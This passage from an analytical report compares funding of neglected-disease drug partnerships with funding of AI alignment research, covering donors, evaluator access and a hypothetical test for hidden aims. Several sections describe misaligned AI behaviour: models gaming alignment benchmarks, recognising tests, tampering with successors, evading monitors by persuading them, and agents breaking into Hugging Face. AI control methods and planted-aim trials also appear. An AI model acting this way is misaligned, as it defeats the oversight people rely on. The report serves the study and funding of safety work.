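| IAVI, 2024 | $132.5 million | US government | 47% |
| MMV, 2000–2023 average | About $100 million a year | Gates Foundation | Over a third from the 2024 grant alone, if income stays at this average |

Five years of assured money from a large donor, on MMV's scale, would let a partnership plan a Phase III trial without stopping halfway to look for funds. Relying on a large donor can also keep fundraising costs down. DNDi spent EUR 2.9 million on fundraising in 2025, or 6% of its income, while IAVI spent $0.6 million in 2024, or 0.5%. The two organisations may define fundraising differently, but the gap is large enough to suggest that raising money from many donors costs more. DNDi accepts this cost as insurance against losing any one of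 them.

### The end of ADVANCE

In early 2025 the United States ended ADVANCE, one of IAVI's largest programmes, for reasons unrelated to its results. ADVANCE paid for HIV vaccine and prevention research with clinics and laboratories in Africa and India. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) had given it about $32 million a year, according to AVAC's *HIV Research & Development at Risk* (2025), and it was due to run until June 2026. Its termination is a natural experiment, because it lets economists see the effect of a change that nobody could ethically have imposed for research.

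On 20 January 2025 the new president ordered a 90-day pause in foreign aid. A week later IAVI received an instruction to stop work on ADVANCE, and on 26 February USAID ended the programme for good. IAVI (2025) announced job cuts the next day. It eventually laid off about 90% of the staff working on ADVANCE, according to GHTC's *Cancellation of a USAID-funded HIV initiative stopped studies midstream* (2026). GHTC is a coalition that campaigns for American funding of global health research, so it has an interest in stressing the damage, but its account is specific:

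| Work under ADVANCE | What happened | Who helped |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I trial of an HIV vaccine in Rwanda, Kenya and South Africa | Stopped as screening of volunteers began; the vaccines later expired | Nobody, as of April 2026 |
| Study of long-acting HIV prevention in 1,200 girls and young women | Ended in Uganda and Zambia, where hundreds lost access to the products; continued on a smaller scale in South Africa | South African government |
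| Manufacture of antibodies for future trials | Finished shortly before the programme ended | No rescue needed |
| Training and equipment for African laboratories | About 40% of the planned work abandoned | Philanthropic donors, for some of the rest |
| Store of HIV samples that scientists worldwide use | Still open but at risk | IAVI, from its own funds |

The sudden stop wasted money that the United States had already spent. The trial's organisers had prepared clinics in three countries and had doses ready, so stopping saved only the cost of the last and most informative part of the trial. IAVI would have lost much less with six months to finish or hand over its studies.

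IAVI had some reserves, but not enough to replace ADVANCE's funding. Its board had set aside $27.9 million, about ten weeks of the organisation's total spending in 2024. Spending all of it would have kept ADVANCE going for ten months. IAVI also had a $20 million credit line, but the bank could refuse to lend. It had leased a new laboratory in Jersey City for nearly 16 years, although few of its grants lasted longer than four. The lease began in December 2024, a month before the stop-work order.

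DNDi keeps a larger security reserve, set at 4.5 months of activity, partly so that it can finish trials already under way and pay to end contracts. The reserve stood at EUR 22.5 million at the end of 2025, or about five months of that year's spending. DNDi did not draw on it in 2025 and covered that year's deficit from other reserves, including EUR 3.5 million from the one it had built up with voucher income. A reserve of this size can protect the patients in a trial and pay for an orderly closure, but it cannot fund another five years of a drug's development.

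Other donors did not replace the American money that IAVI lost. Its income from grants without donor restrictions fell from $125.9 million in 2024 to $78.4 million in 2025, according to ProcurementExpress' *Audit 409438* (2026), which reproduces data from IAVI's federal audit. US government funding fell by $33.7 million, about what ADVANCE had been worth, and funding from all other sources fell by $13.8 million. These figures leave out gifts that donors had reserved for future work, so IAVI's finances may be somewhat better than this. The US government still provided 36% of the 2025 total.

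CEPI, which funds outbreak vaccines, slowed its support for IAVI's Lassa vaccine without ending it. It had been paying IAVI to prepare the next trial before the current one was finished, which saves time if the vaccine works but wastes money if it doesn't. With funds scarcer, CEPI decided to pay for one step at a time, and the two organizations began looking for other donors to share the later costs. A partnership can manage this much more easily than a termination notice, though patients in West Africa may wait longer for a vaccine.

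BRILLIANT, a group of African researchers led by Glenda Gray, was the other main HIV vaccine effort hurt by the USAID cuts. It lost a $45 million grant just before its first vaccine trial. Gray told Dumiak and Abboud that no single funder would take on the whole programme, so her team would have to fund it with smaller grants and aim for less. Her vaccines went into cold storage while she looked for money for a shorter trial.

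Partnerships that received less American money had a different year. The US government supplied only about 4% of DNDi's income in 2025. Spending by GARDP, the antibiotics partnership that DNDi incubated, rose from EUR 26.1 million to EUR 32 million. These organisations differ in too many ways for a precise comparison, but we would expect this pattern if dependence on a single government made the difference.

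IAVI itself survived, and in July 2025 it began another HIV vaccine trial, which uses a modified gorilla virus to deliver the vaccine, according to AVAC's *State of the Field* (2025).

### Partnerships that closed or merged

DNDi, MMV and IAVI have each lasted more than twenty years, so they are not a typical sample. Woo and Helble counted at least 25 partnerships in 2004, while Vieira and colleagues found only 16 for their 2021 study. The two teams may have used different definitions, but several partnerships disappeared.

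OneWorld Health, founded in San Francisco in 2000, ran trials in India of the old antibiotic paromomycin as a treatment for leishmaniasis and won approval for it there in 2006. By most standards this was a quick success, but the organisation depended mainly on the Gates Foundation and never built a broad base of donors. In 2011 it became part of PATH, a much larger global health nonprofit.

Aeras developed tuberculosis vaccines, and its best-known early candidate failed in a large trial in South African infants in 2013. In September 2018, Aeras and GlaxoSmithKline reported that another vaccine, M72, had prevented about half of tuberculosis cases in infected adults. Aeras still shut down that year and passed much of its work to IAVI. A research institute set up by the Gates Foundation, which had been Aeras's main donor, later took on M72.

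Funders were still interested in tuberculosis vaccines. The disease's share of neglected-disease vaccine funding rose from 5% in 2018 to 12% in 2023, and Impact Global Health cites M72's expensive late trials as an example of how a promising product attracts money. But the money went to other organisations, so a donor can keep supporting a cause and still leave the partnership that did the early work.

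The International Partnership for Microbicides spent two decades developing a vaginal ring that slowly releases an HIV drug. In two large trials the ring reduced infections by around 30%, and the European Medicines Agency endorsed it in 2020. In 2022 the Population Council, an older and larger nonprofit, took over the ring and the partnership's other assets.

Work on paromomycin, M72 and the ring all continued after the partnerships that had developed them closed. This is a point in the model's favour, because a nonprofit that closes can give its work to another without negotiating a price. But partnerships' joint reports count products and rarely mention the partnerships that have closed. A donor who reads only those reports would underestimate how often a partnership's staff have to start again elsewhere.

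### When a company loses its investors

A venture-backed drug company has a similar problem. It typically raises enough money for one or two years, and at the end of 2025 DNDi's donors had committed funds at least that far ahead. Investors also tend to pull back at the same time, such as when interest rates rise or biotech shares fall, which hurts good companies along with bad ones.

If a venture-funded company's investors refuse to put in more money, it can offer shares to new investors at a lower price, which may attract people who thought the old price too high. A partnership can't do this because it has no shares to sell. Its remaining donors might reason that their money matters more once others have left, but they gain nothing for themselves by giving more.

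If nobody invests, the company sells its patents and equipment and pays its creditors. Its shareholders divide whatever is left, so they have a reason to look for a buyer. They can find one for a cancer drug with plausible sales, but a sleeping sickness drug may have no buyer at any price.

VaxGen went through much of this after its HIV vaccine trials failed. It turned to an $877.5 million contract to supply an anthrax vaccine for the US government's emergency stockpile. The government cancelled the contract in December 2006, when VaxGen missed a deadline for starting a trial. VaxGen laid off about half its staff within weeks, sold the anthrax vaccine to a competitor in 2008, and merged with a diagnostics company in 2010. Its HIV vaccine had no commercial future by then. The rights went to a nonprofit founded by former VaxGen staff, and the vaccine became one half of the combination tested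 in the RV144 trial.

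## Which alignment work lacks paying customers, and who funds it now

VaxGen found a buyer for its anthrax vaccine but not for its HIV vaccine. Similarly, companies will pay for some alignment research, but the rest needs money from donors or governments.

### Work that companies pay for

Some alignment work protects a customer's own business. A bank that uses an AI system to answer account holders' questions will pay a security firm to test whether a stranger could trick the system into revealing somebody's balance. The bank may also buy software that monitors the system and blocks unwanted actions.

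Theorem, a startup that develops formal verification, is a current example. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, and companies need it more as AI systems write more of their code. Theorem began as a research nonprofit, with support from the largest funder of AI safety, according to Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025). A bank would gain enough from verified code to pay for it, even though its account holders would also benefit without paying.

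AI companies do other alignment work themselves because it improves their products. Programmers will not keep paying for a coding assistant that ignores instructions or deletes their files. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic therefore train systems like ChatGPT and Claude on people's ratings of the systems' answers. Rivals can copy a published training method for free, but the company that invented it still sells a better product. A donor who paid for this work would mostly save the companies money.

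### Work that nobody buys

Basic theory is the furthest from a product. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying how to design rules and incentives for AI systems, including what a system should remember and forget. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes their project. If the project succeeds, every developer and regulator can use the results, so a company that paid for them would gain no advantage over its rivals.

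Open test suites have many users but no obvious buyer. Coefficient Giving paid for Cybench, a Stanford test of whether an AI system could carry out cyberattacks, and supported LAB-Bench, a similar test for biology. Developers run both before releasing new models. These are not strictly alignment tests, because they measure what harm a system could do, not whether its aims are harmful. A company could pay for a private test, but outsiders could not then compare its results with anyone else's.

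Replication means repeating someone else's measurement to see whether the result holds. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, comes close to this when it tests new models itself instead of relying on the developers' scores. Journalists, governments and rival companies use its data for free. Coefficient Giving, which funds Epoch, says there is often little commercial incentive to produce such data.

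Companies have even less reason to pay for findings that would slow a product. OpenAI did bring in outside investigators after its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) points out that one of the investigators, the nonprofit Redwood Research, depends on grants. A firm that depended on OpenAI's fees would be tempted to play down bad news. Before an accident, a company has little reason to commission research that might delay its next model, and other websites and their users benefit from such research without paying for it.

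Redwood also helped develop AI control, a set of safeguards meant to work even if an AI system tries to get around them. For example, a weaker but more trusted model can check a stronger one's work. Any developer can copy the method, and the public is safest if all of them do.

Rich companies may still leave such a method undeveloped. Suppose it costs $10 million to develop and would save each of five AI companies $4 million in accidents. Together they would save $20 million, but no company would pay for it alone, and each would rather wait for another to do so. If one company stood to save $12 million, it would pay for the method and the other four would get it free. The public might gain far more than the companies, but the companies don't count that gain when deciding whether to pay.

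### Safety as a global public good

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies and governments face the same free-rider problem with AI safety as with drug research, so the world spends too little on safety. Many of its authors work at Oxford University or the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

They also distinguish between goods by how many people have to contribute. Some goods need only one success. Once somebody finds a reliable way to prove that an AI system is safe, everyone can use it, so it makes sense to concentrate money on a few strong teams. Other goods depend on the weakest link. If one careless developer can cause a disaster, a free safety method helps only as far as that developer adopts it, which research grants for discovering the method cannot ensure.

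Publishing everything also has a cost, because some safety knowledge helps people build more powerful or dangerous systems. Blomquist and colleagues call this the "safety-capability paradox". Their example is interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI system. It may help people supervise AI, but it may also help them develop riskier uses. They sort safety work according to how easily developers can separate it from capability:

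| Easier to separate | Harder to separate |
|---|---|
| Tools that detect harmful content | Technical alignment research |
| Testing procedures | Tests that need advanced AI reasoning |
| Plans for responding to accidents | Reliability improvements |
| Shutdown mechanisms and access controls | Ways for people to supervise very capable AI |

The right-hand column includes much of what most researchers mean by alignment. Another of the 60 British-funded projects shows the difficulty. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford want to make AI training results easier to predict, which would help developers avoid unwanted behaviour. They will also test whether a related change makes training faster and improves performance, which AI companies would pay for even if they had no interest in safety.

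*Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, notes that a model able to find and repair security holes can also help an attacker exploit them. The company offers outside researchers up to $50,000 in credits for its training service, partly to find out whether training can improve defensive skills more than offensive ones.

Blomquist and colleagues suggest sharing sensitive results through trusted intermediaries, or publishing only the general method. That would limit misuse, but it turns a public good into a club good, which many people can use at once but whose owner can exclude others. Someone then has to decide who gets access. Blomquist and colleagues also warn of safety-washing, in which a developer describes ordinary capability research as safety work. A donor who cannot tell the two apart may end up paying for a company's product development.

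Calling safety a public good could even reduce its supply. If companies expect to have to give away their safety research, they may do less of it. And if safety is seen as everybody's responsibility, the few companies that build the most powerful systems may find it easier to avoid theirs.

### Startups and the neglected problems

Some people in the field want investor-backed companies to do more alignment work, mainly because investors have far more money. *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment* (Fox, 2025) reports that venture investors put $131.5 billion into AI startups in 2024, and estimates that global spending on alignment, including by AI companies, was then less than $400 million a year. A startup can also pay its staff partly in shares, which helps it compete with OpenAI and Anthropic for researchers.

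Advocates also expect a product to spread faster than a paper. A hospital's managers may never read alignment research, but they know how to buy commercial software that comes with support. Once such software exists, a regulator can more easily require it.

They also see sales as a check on bad ideas. If nobody buys a monitoring tool, its makers find out within months, whereas a researcher on grants can spend years on a method that no developer wants. Grants can distort research in other ways. Braun (2026), in *Dan Braun's Shortform*, complains that job and funding incentives in AI safety discourage ambitious projects. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research replied that ambition has drawbacks too, and that interpretability had probably harmed the field by occupying researchers who could have done more useful work.

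The main objection to startups is that customers pay to solve problems they already have. A company whose chatbot insults people will buy a filter right away, but few companies would pay to prevent deception by systems that nobody has built yet. A startup that needs revenue is therefore likely to drift towards selling filters or making AI more capable. It also has reasons to keep its methods secret, especially if its investors hope to sell it to a large AI company.

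Critics often cite Anthropic, which was founded to make AI safer and now competes to build the most powerful systems. Its defenders reply that its position lets it influence policy, for instance by arguing for limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. One company is too few to establish a pattern. Founders can register a startup as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated purpose alongside profit, but investors still expect a return.

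The two sides are partly talking about different work. Revenue is a reasonable guide to the value of a monitoring tool, but even an excellent mathematical proof or replication would earn nothing, and many advocates of startups accept that donors must fund such research. Theorem's history suggests a sensible division in which donors support a method until someone can tell whether it works, and investors take over once it has customers.

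### Who pays for the rest

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, provides most of the donated money. Its main backers are Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and training for the field. It expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and it committed $352 million in August alone.

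The figures in the table come from *AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest that relies partly on its own estimates. They cover AI safety broadly, including policy work, so only part of the money goes to alignment.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Who chooses the projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Its own staff, about 70 of whom work on AI safety |
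| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Mostly wealthy donors, on Longview's advice |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | A team led by an OpenAI co-founder |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Its own staff |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | An organised review process, with money from the investor Jaan Tallinn |
| Manifund | $6 million | $6 million | Individuals to whom it gives budgets |

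With a few smaller funders, the digest's figures add up to about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026, though they count some grants twice. Coefficient Giving's share falls from nearly three-quarters to a little over half. The 2026 figures are less certain. Longview's, for example, depends on the second half of the year matching the first.

Most of these organisations award grants and leave the research to the recipients. Coefficient Giving comes closest to managing a portfolio. It looks for gaps, encourages its grantees to plan bigger projects, and helps to start organisations it thinks should exist. Its *Project Tailwind* invites founders to take on problems "that no one owns". Separate teams plan for faster and slower AI progress. But each grantee runs its own programme, and Coefficient Giving's main way of stopping a project is to refuse the next grant.

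It decides quickly. A typical grant needs approval from only one person besides the employee who investigated it. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman received $10 million for a new institute 12 days after the first conversation. Redwood's latest support, more than $70 million, covers two years, and Epoch's $68 million covers three. Drug partnerships receive grants that are about as short, although a clinical trial usually takes far longer than an AI experiment.

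Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. In 2023, four people distributing money through Manifund gave $143,000 to start Timaeus, a research group that later merged into Resolution, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*. Manifund chose this example to raise money, so it doesn't show how often small early grants lead to such results.

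The main public programme is much smaller. The UK government's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025, when Irving was the institute's chief scientist. By February 2026 governments, companies and charities had put in £27 million. The project drew more than 800 applicants from 42 countries. The institute invited 101 of them to submit full proposals and helped them improve their plans. Expert reviewers and a board then chose 60 to fund, at an average of £450,000 each.

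Grantees could also receive computing time and advice from the institute's researchers, and private funders offered to invest in commercial projects. This is more help than many funders give, but the 60 projects remain separate, and the institute chose them in a single competition. In February it said a second round would open in the summer, but the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* has since announced that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026. Researchers who hoped to continue their work with a second grant will probably need another funder.

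Two pooled funds are smaller still. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which JueYan Zhang founded in 2023 to fill urgent gaps, raised about $30 million in three years. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with just over $10 million from those companies and several philanthropists. Coefficient Giving now commits about that much every four days. The Forum manages the fund, so it is unlikely to fund research that would slow its member companies' products.

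Fox proposed a much larger public fund in March 2025. He calculated that world spending on alignment would rise almost tenfold if the 11 countries that had set up or promised AI safety institutes contributed 1% of their public research budgets. Governments have not done this, and private donors have provided most of the growth in funding since.

Money may no longer be the main constraint for the strongest organisations. Coefficient Giving called the field "profoundly underfunded" in October 2025, but in 2026 it said that staff time was the main limit on its own work, and that there were more promising projects than people to carry them out.

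Many grantees also want to avoid depending on one funder, much as DNDi does with its 25% limit. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that the research nonprofit received commitments from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others in a single year. Having several donors protects FAR.AI if one decides to stop giving, but less so if their wealth falls at the same time.

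### Donors with fortunes in AI

Much of the money for alignment comes from people and organisations that AI has made rich or richer. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, though a spokesperson said that he and Tuna had moved their stake to an undisclosed nonprofit to avoid profiting personally (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). If the nonprofit uses that stake to make grants, its budget will still rise and fall with Anthropic's share price.

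Anthropic's flotation on 19 November 2026 greatly increased the sums involved. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, describes three sources of future donations:

| Source | Size | When the money could move |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | 5% of the company, worth $74 billion on 23 November | No timetable announced |
| Employees' pledges and the company's matching gifts | About $76 billion at $95 a share | Mostly from spring 2027 |
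| Seven founders' pledges of 80% of their shares | $112 billion at the offer price of $83 | Some from about May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |

The founders' pledges are not legally binding, and Anthropic describes them in its filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not decided who will receive the money. Employees may also put their shares into donor-advised funds, which give donors an immediate tax deduction but have no deadline for passing the money on to charities. Alignment work will have to compete with causes such as global health and animal welfare for both the founders' and the employees' money.

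The fund, the employees' pledges and the matching gifts were together worth about $156 billion at $95 a share, but $144 billion on 23 November, when the shares closed at $87.64. Canelakes writes that Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company each time its value rises by 50% above a set baseline, reportedly the offer price.

Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies now depends on what those companies are worth. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expected AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes if both Anthropic and OpenAI went public. Anthropic went public after Stan wrote, which strengthened the link.

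An AI industry crash would test this funding. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose around 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person he consulted relayed an AI system's estimate of 10% but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that Tallinn, Moskovitz and the OpenAI Foundation are heavily exposed to such a crash.

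If Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund lost 80% of its 23 November value, it would still hold about $15 billion, eight times what the funders in the digest expected to give in 2026. The more immediate danger is to organisations that have hired staff and rented computers because they expected larger grants.

Another person Chen consulted suggested that a crash might matter less than it seems, because safety funding would be less valuable if AI development also slowed. That is plausible if the whole industry stalls. But Anthropic's shares could also collapse because a competitor overtook it or a government shut it down, and AI development would then continue elsewhere with less money for safety research.

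A boom creates a different problem, because donors with more money at stake have more to lose from bad news about the companies. The Public Benefit Fund belongs entirely to Anthropic, and OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million. Neither fact shows that a donor has influenced results, but a researcher who wants to study whether Claude should be on sale would have good reason to look for funding elsewhere.

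## Testing the comparison between neglected diseases and alignment

The case for an alignment partnership is an argument from analogy. Partnerships have produced drugs that no company would pay for, and some alignment work also has no paying customer, so a partnership might be able to supply it. Put together from the evidence on drug partnerships and on AI companies' current practice, the argument needs seven premises:

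1. No adequate market pays for the work.
2. Its backers can specify the product in advance, as a target product profile does for a drug.
3. Companies will lend what only they have.
4. An independent test can show whether the product works.
5. Someone will adopt it.
6. There is enough time to develop it.
7. The donors can be independent of the industry.

If each premise had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all seven were true would be 21% (0.8⁷). But far more of the premises are true for some kinds of alignment work than for others, so a partnership can improve its chances by choosing a product for which more of them are true.

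### A different kind of market failure

Unlike people with sleeping sickness, AI companies could pay for the shared work they need, but each would rather have another company pay. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that a powerful state may gain enough from AI safety to pay for it alone, and a large company might too. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in the capacity to evaluate AI independently (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Together that is about $400 million a year, more than Coefficient Giving committed to technical AI safety, security and training in 2025. A donor who paid for the same work might only save the companies money.

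However, Anthropic chose Accenture and is paying it to examine Anthropic's own models. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better. The gap in the market is therefore narrower than alignment as a whole. The market lacks evidence which outsiders can compare across companies and which no developer controls. The companies can at least afford to contribute computing time, so donors would not have to cover everything.

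### Writing the profile

MMV can ask for a single-dose cure because doctors agree on what a cure is, but nobody can specify an aligned model in the same way. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and that companies' safety claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove. She wants outside investigators to form hypotheses and look for evidence in many ways. Such open-ended science suits a research grant better than a product specification.

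A specification could also make matters worse. Companies report their models' scores on alignment benchmarks, but Cotra notes that training may have taught the models to game these tests. If a profile required only high scores, developers could meet it without making anything safer.

Malaria researchers have a similar problem with drug resistance, and MMV tests for it when choosing compounds. The profile for an alignment tool could require the tool to keep working after somebody has trained a model to evade it. Writing such a profile is feasible for a tool with a limited purpose, such as finding a hidden aim that researchers have planted in a model, but not yet for a general guarantee of alignment. Even a clear profile would not be enough to produce that guarantee, since there is still no HIV vaccine although IAVI has always known roughly what one should do.

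### What companies will lend

A drug company gives up little by sharing a compound with DNDi, but an AI developer that allows outside tests of its model risks unfavorable findings about its main product.

Even so, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, an outside organization, access to their most capable internal models in a pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The access included raw chains of thought, the working notes that a model writes before it answers.

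Publication has been harder to agree on. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be free to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports, citing two people familiar with the discussions, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies worried that evaluators would take secrets to rivals. One idea under discussion, barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once, would make it harder for a partnership to compare models from several developers.

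Anthropic's final terms gave METR more freedom than these reports suggested. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access". According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, six METR employees received company equipment, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic keeps these six apart from METR's other staff. Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights, and at the lowest of its three levels of access, they need Anthropic's approval to publish anything.

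OpenAI's terms are narrower. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI looking for models that try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors during training, testing or internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without really doing the task).

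OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than that. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that the pilot fell short of the promise, but praised the choice of evaluators and pointed out that OpenAI had admitted them voluntarily.

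| | DNDi and a drug company | METR at Anthropic | Evaluators at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company lends | Compounds, data and know-how | Internal tools and systems | Access for an agreed set of questions |
| What it keeps back | Rights for other diseases | Customer data, confidential legal advice and, by default, model architecture | Anything outside the agreed scope |
| Who decides what to publish | DNDi puts early results in the public domain where it can | METR, but Anthropic can require redactions in set categories | The evaluators, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
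| If the company withdraws | DNDi keeps its licence and can find another manufacturer | METR loses access | The evaluators lose access |

The last row matters most for a partnership. Another manufacturer can make fexinidazole, but only Anthropic can provide its unreleased models. A partnership could reduce its dependence on AI companies by doing its early work on models that anyone can download, and asking the companies for access only when it has a tool worth trying on their systems.

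Anthropic's restriction on sharing architecture details could also matter. Anthropic considers these details likely to leak and seldom relevant to risk, but will share them with special approval. A test that examines a model's internals might often need that approval, while one that only asks the model questions would not.

### Evidence that a product works

Drugs have controlled trials and regulators. No regulator certifies that an AI system is free of hidden aims, and the system itself complicates the test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing a finished model shortly before its release is not enough:

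- A misaligned model could do harm inside the company before anyone releases it, for instance by tampering with its successor.
- Safety depends partly on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model.
- A model may recognise that it is in a test and behave differently.

Expert reviews help, but they depend heavily on judgement. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment in July 2026. According to 春夏冬, the reviewers agreed, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and they doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. They thought Anthropic's benchmark of how well models conceal their actions was a poor guide to whether a model could evade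 the company's monitoring, because it didn't cover tactics such as persuading the monitor that a harmful action was legitimate.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Huo's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports broader doubts about the science of evaluation.

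Chagas disease, for which DNDi is helping to develop a test of cure alongside new drugs, offers a better parallel than malaria. An alignment partnership could similarly start with the measuring tool. In a blind trial, researchers would train some models to have a secret aim, mix them with ordinary models, and see whether the tool's developers could use it to tell them apart. The result would be clear, but the trial's main weakness is that planted aims may be easier to find than aims that arise by accident, much as a vaccine that protects monkeys may fail in people. The trial would therefore identify useless tools, but a tool that passed might still miss a real case.

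### Who would use it

The Global Fund buys malaria drugs, and health ministries follow the WHO's guidelines. A free alignment test would not need a buyer. A developer could download it and have results within days, whereas tafenoquine took years to reach routine use in Thailand. But no developer would have to use the test, and one that expected to fail would have good reason to avoid it.

Independent evaluators would probably be the first users of a shared test. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports a warning from Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, that inconsistent methods make evaluators' results hard to compare. A shared test would make comparison easier. She also noted that testing a model alone can miss the effect of the software that lets it use tools and carry out tasks. The test would therefore have to cover complete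 AI agents.

Competitors might adopt it as well. Cotra writes that AI companies' researchers learn about rivals' safety methods mainly from published documents, because sharing them privately is legally and socially difficult. These documents usually lack the detail another company would need to copy a method, so a partnership that published working code would supply what is missing.

Careless developers are a harder case, since they would probably adopt a test only if a government or a large customer required it. Anthropic aims to have a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support evaluators inside AI companies. A partnership could supply the test for such a scheme but could not require developers to use it.

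### Ten years or two

Acoziborole took 17 years to win its first approval. Many forecasters expect AI to transform the economy and scientific research much sooner. Cotra thinks it is hard to confidently put an upper limit on the risk even over a few months, because AI might suddenly start to improve itself.

As an illustration, if transformative AI had an even chance of arriving in any three-year period, a ten-year project would have about a 10% chance of finishing first, compared with 79% for a one-year project. In that case, copying the usual schedule of a drug partnership would make little sense.

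Much of what slows drug development has no equivalent in software. Alignment researchers don't have to find patients in rural Congo or follow them for 18 months, and they can repeat a failed experiment the same week. AI systems can also write much of the code, although the partnership would then have to make sure that a model with hidden aims had not weakened the test.

Setting up the organisation may take longer than the first experiments. IAVI opened two years after the conference that led to it. An alignment partnership would therefore do better to start inside an existing nonprofit, as GARDP did inside DNDi. It would also have to continue its work after its first release, because a test that works on today's models may fail on the next generation.

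### Donors with a stake

Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially. Many of the largest alignment donors would have trouble meeting that standard because their wealth comes from AI companies.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not independent enough for its role. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. He says an accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to give up the audit. He adds that Anthropic can take back any authority it gives METR.

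METR's defenders can point to its published review by Jurkovic and colleagues, which Anthropic had the right to veto or to redact in any part. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions before publication, although these were far from flattering. But outsiders cannot tell from a published review how Anthropic would respond to a finding that threatened a major product.

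DNDi's limit of 25% for any one donor would not solve this problem, because four donors with shares in AI companies could provide all the money. A partnership could also limit the total from such donors, but it would then have to raise the rest from governments and foundations with other sources of wealth. That would make it more independent but harder to fund.

### An illustrative alignment partnership

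A test for hidden aims meets more of the seven conditions than most alignment work does. The partnership used here to illustrate this is hypothetical, and its figures are invented. It has a budget of $12 million a year and one product, an open, regularly updated test of whether a model pursues aims it conceals from its developer.

| Feature | Minimum | Ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Finds planted aims that its developers have not seen | 80% | 95% |
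| Raises false alarms on ordinary models | 5% | 1% |
| Loses accuracy when someone trains a model to evade it | No more than 10 percentage points | No more than 2 points |
| Computing cost per model | $50,000 | $5,000 |
| Time to run | One week | One day |
| Updates | Every six months | Every three months |
| Price to users | Free | Free |

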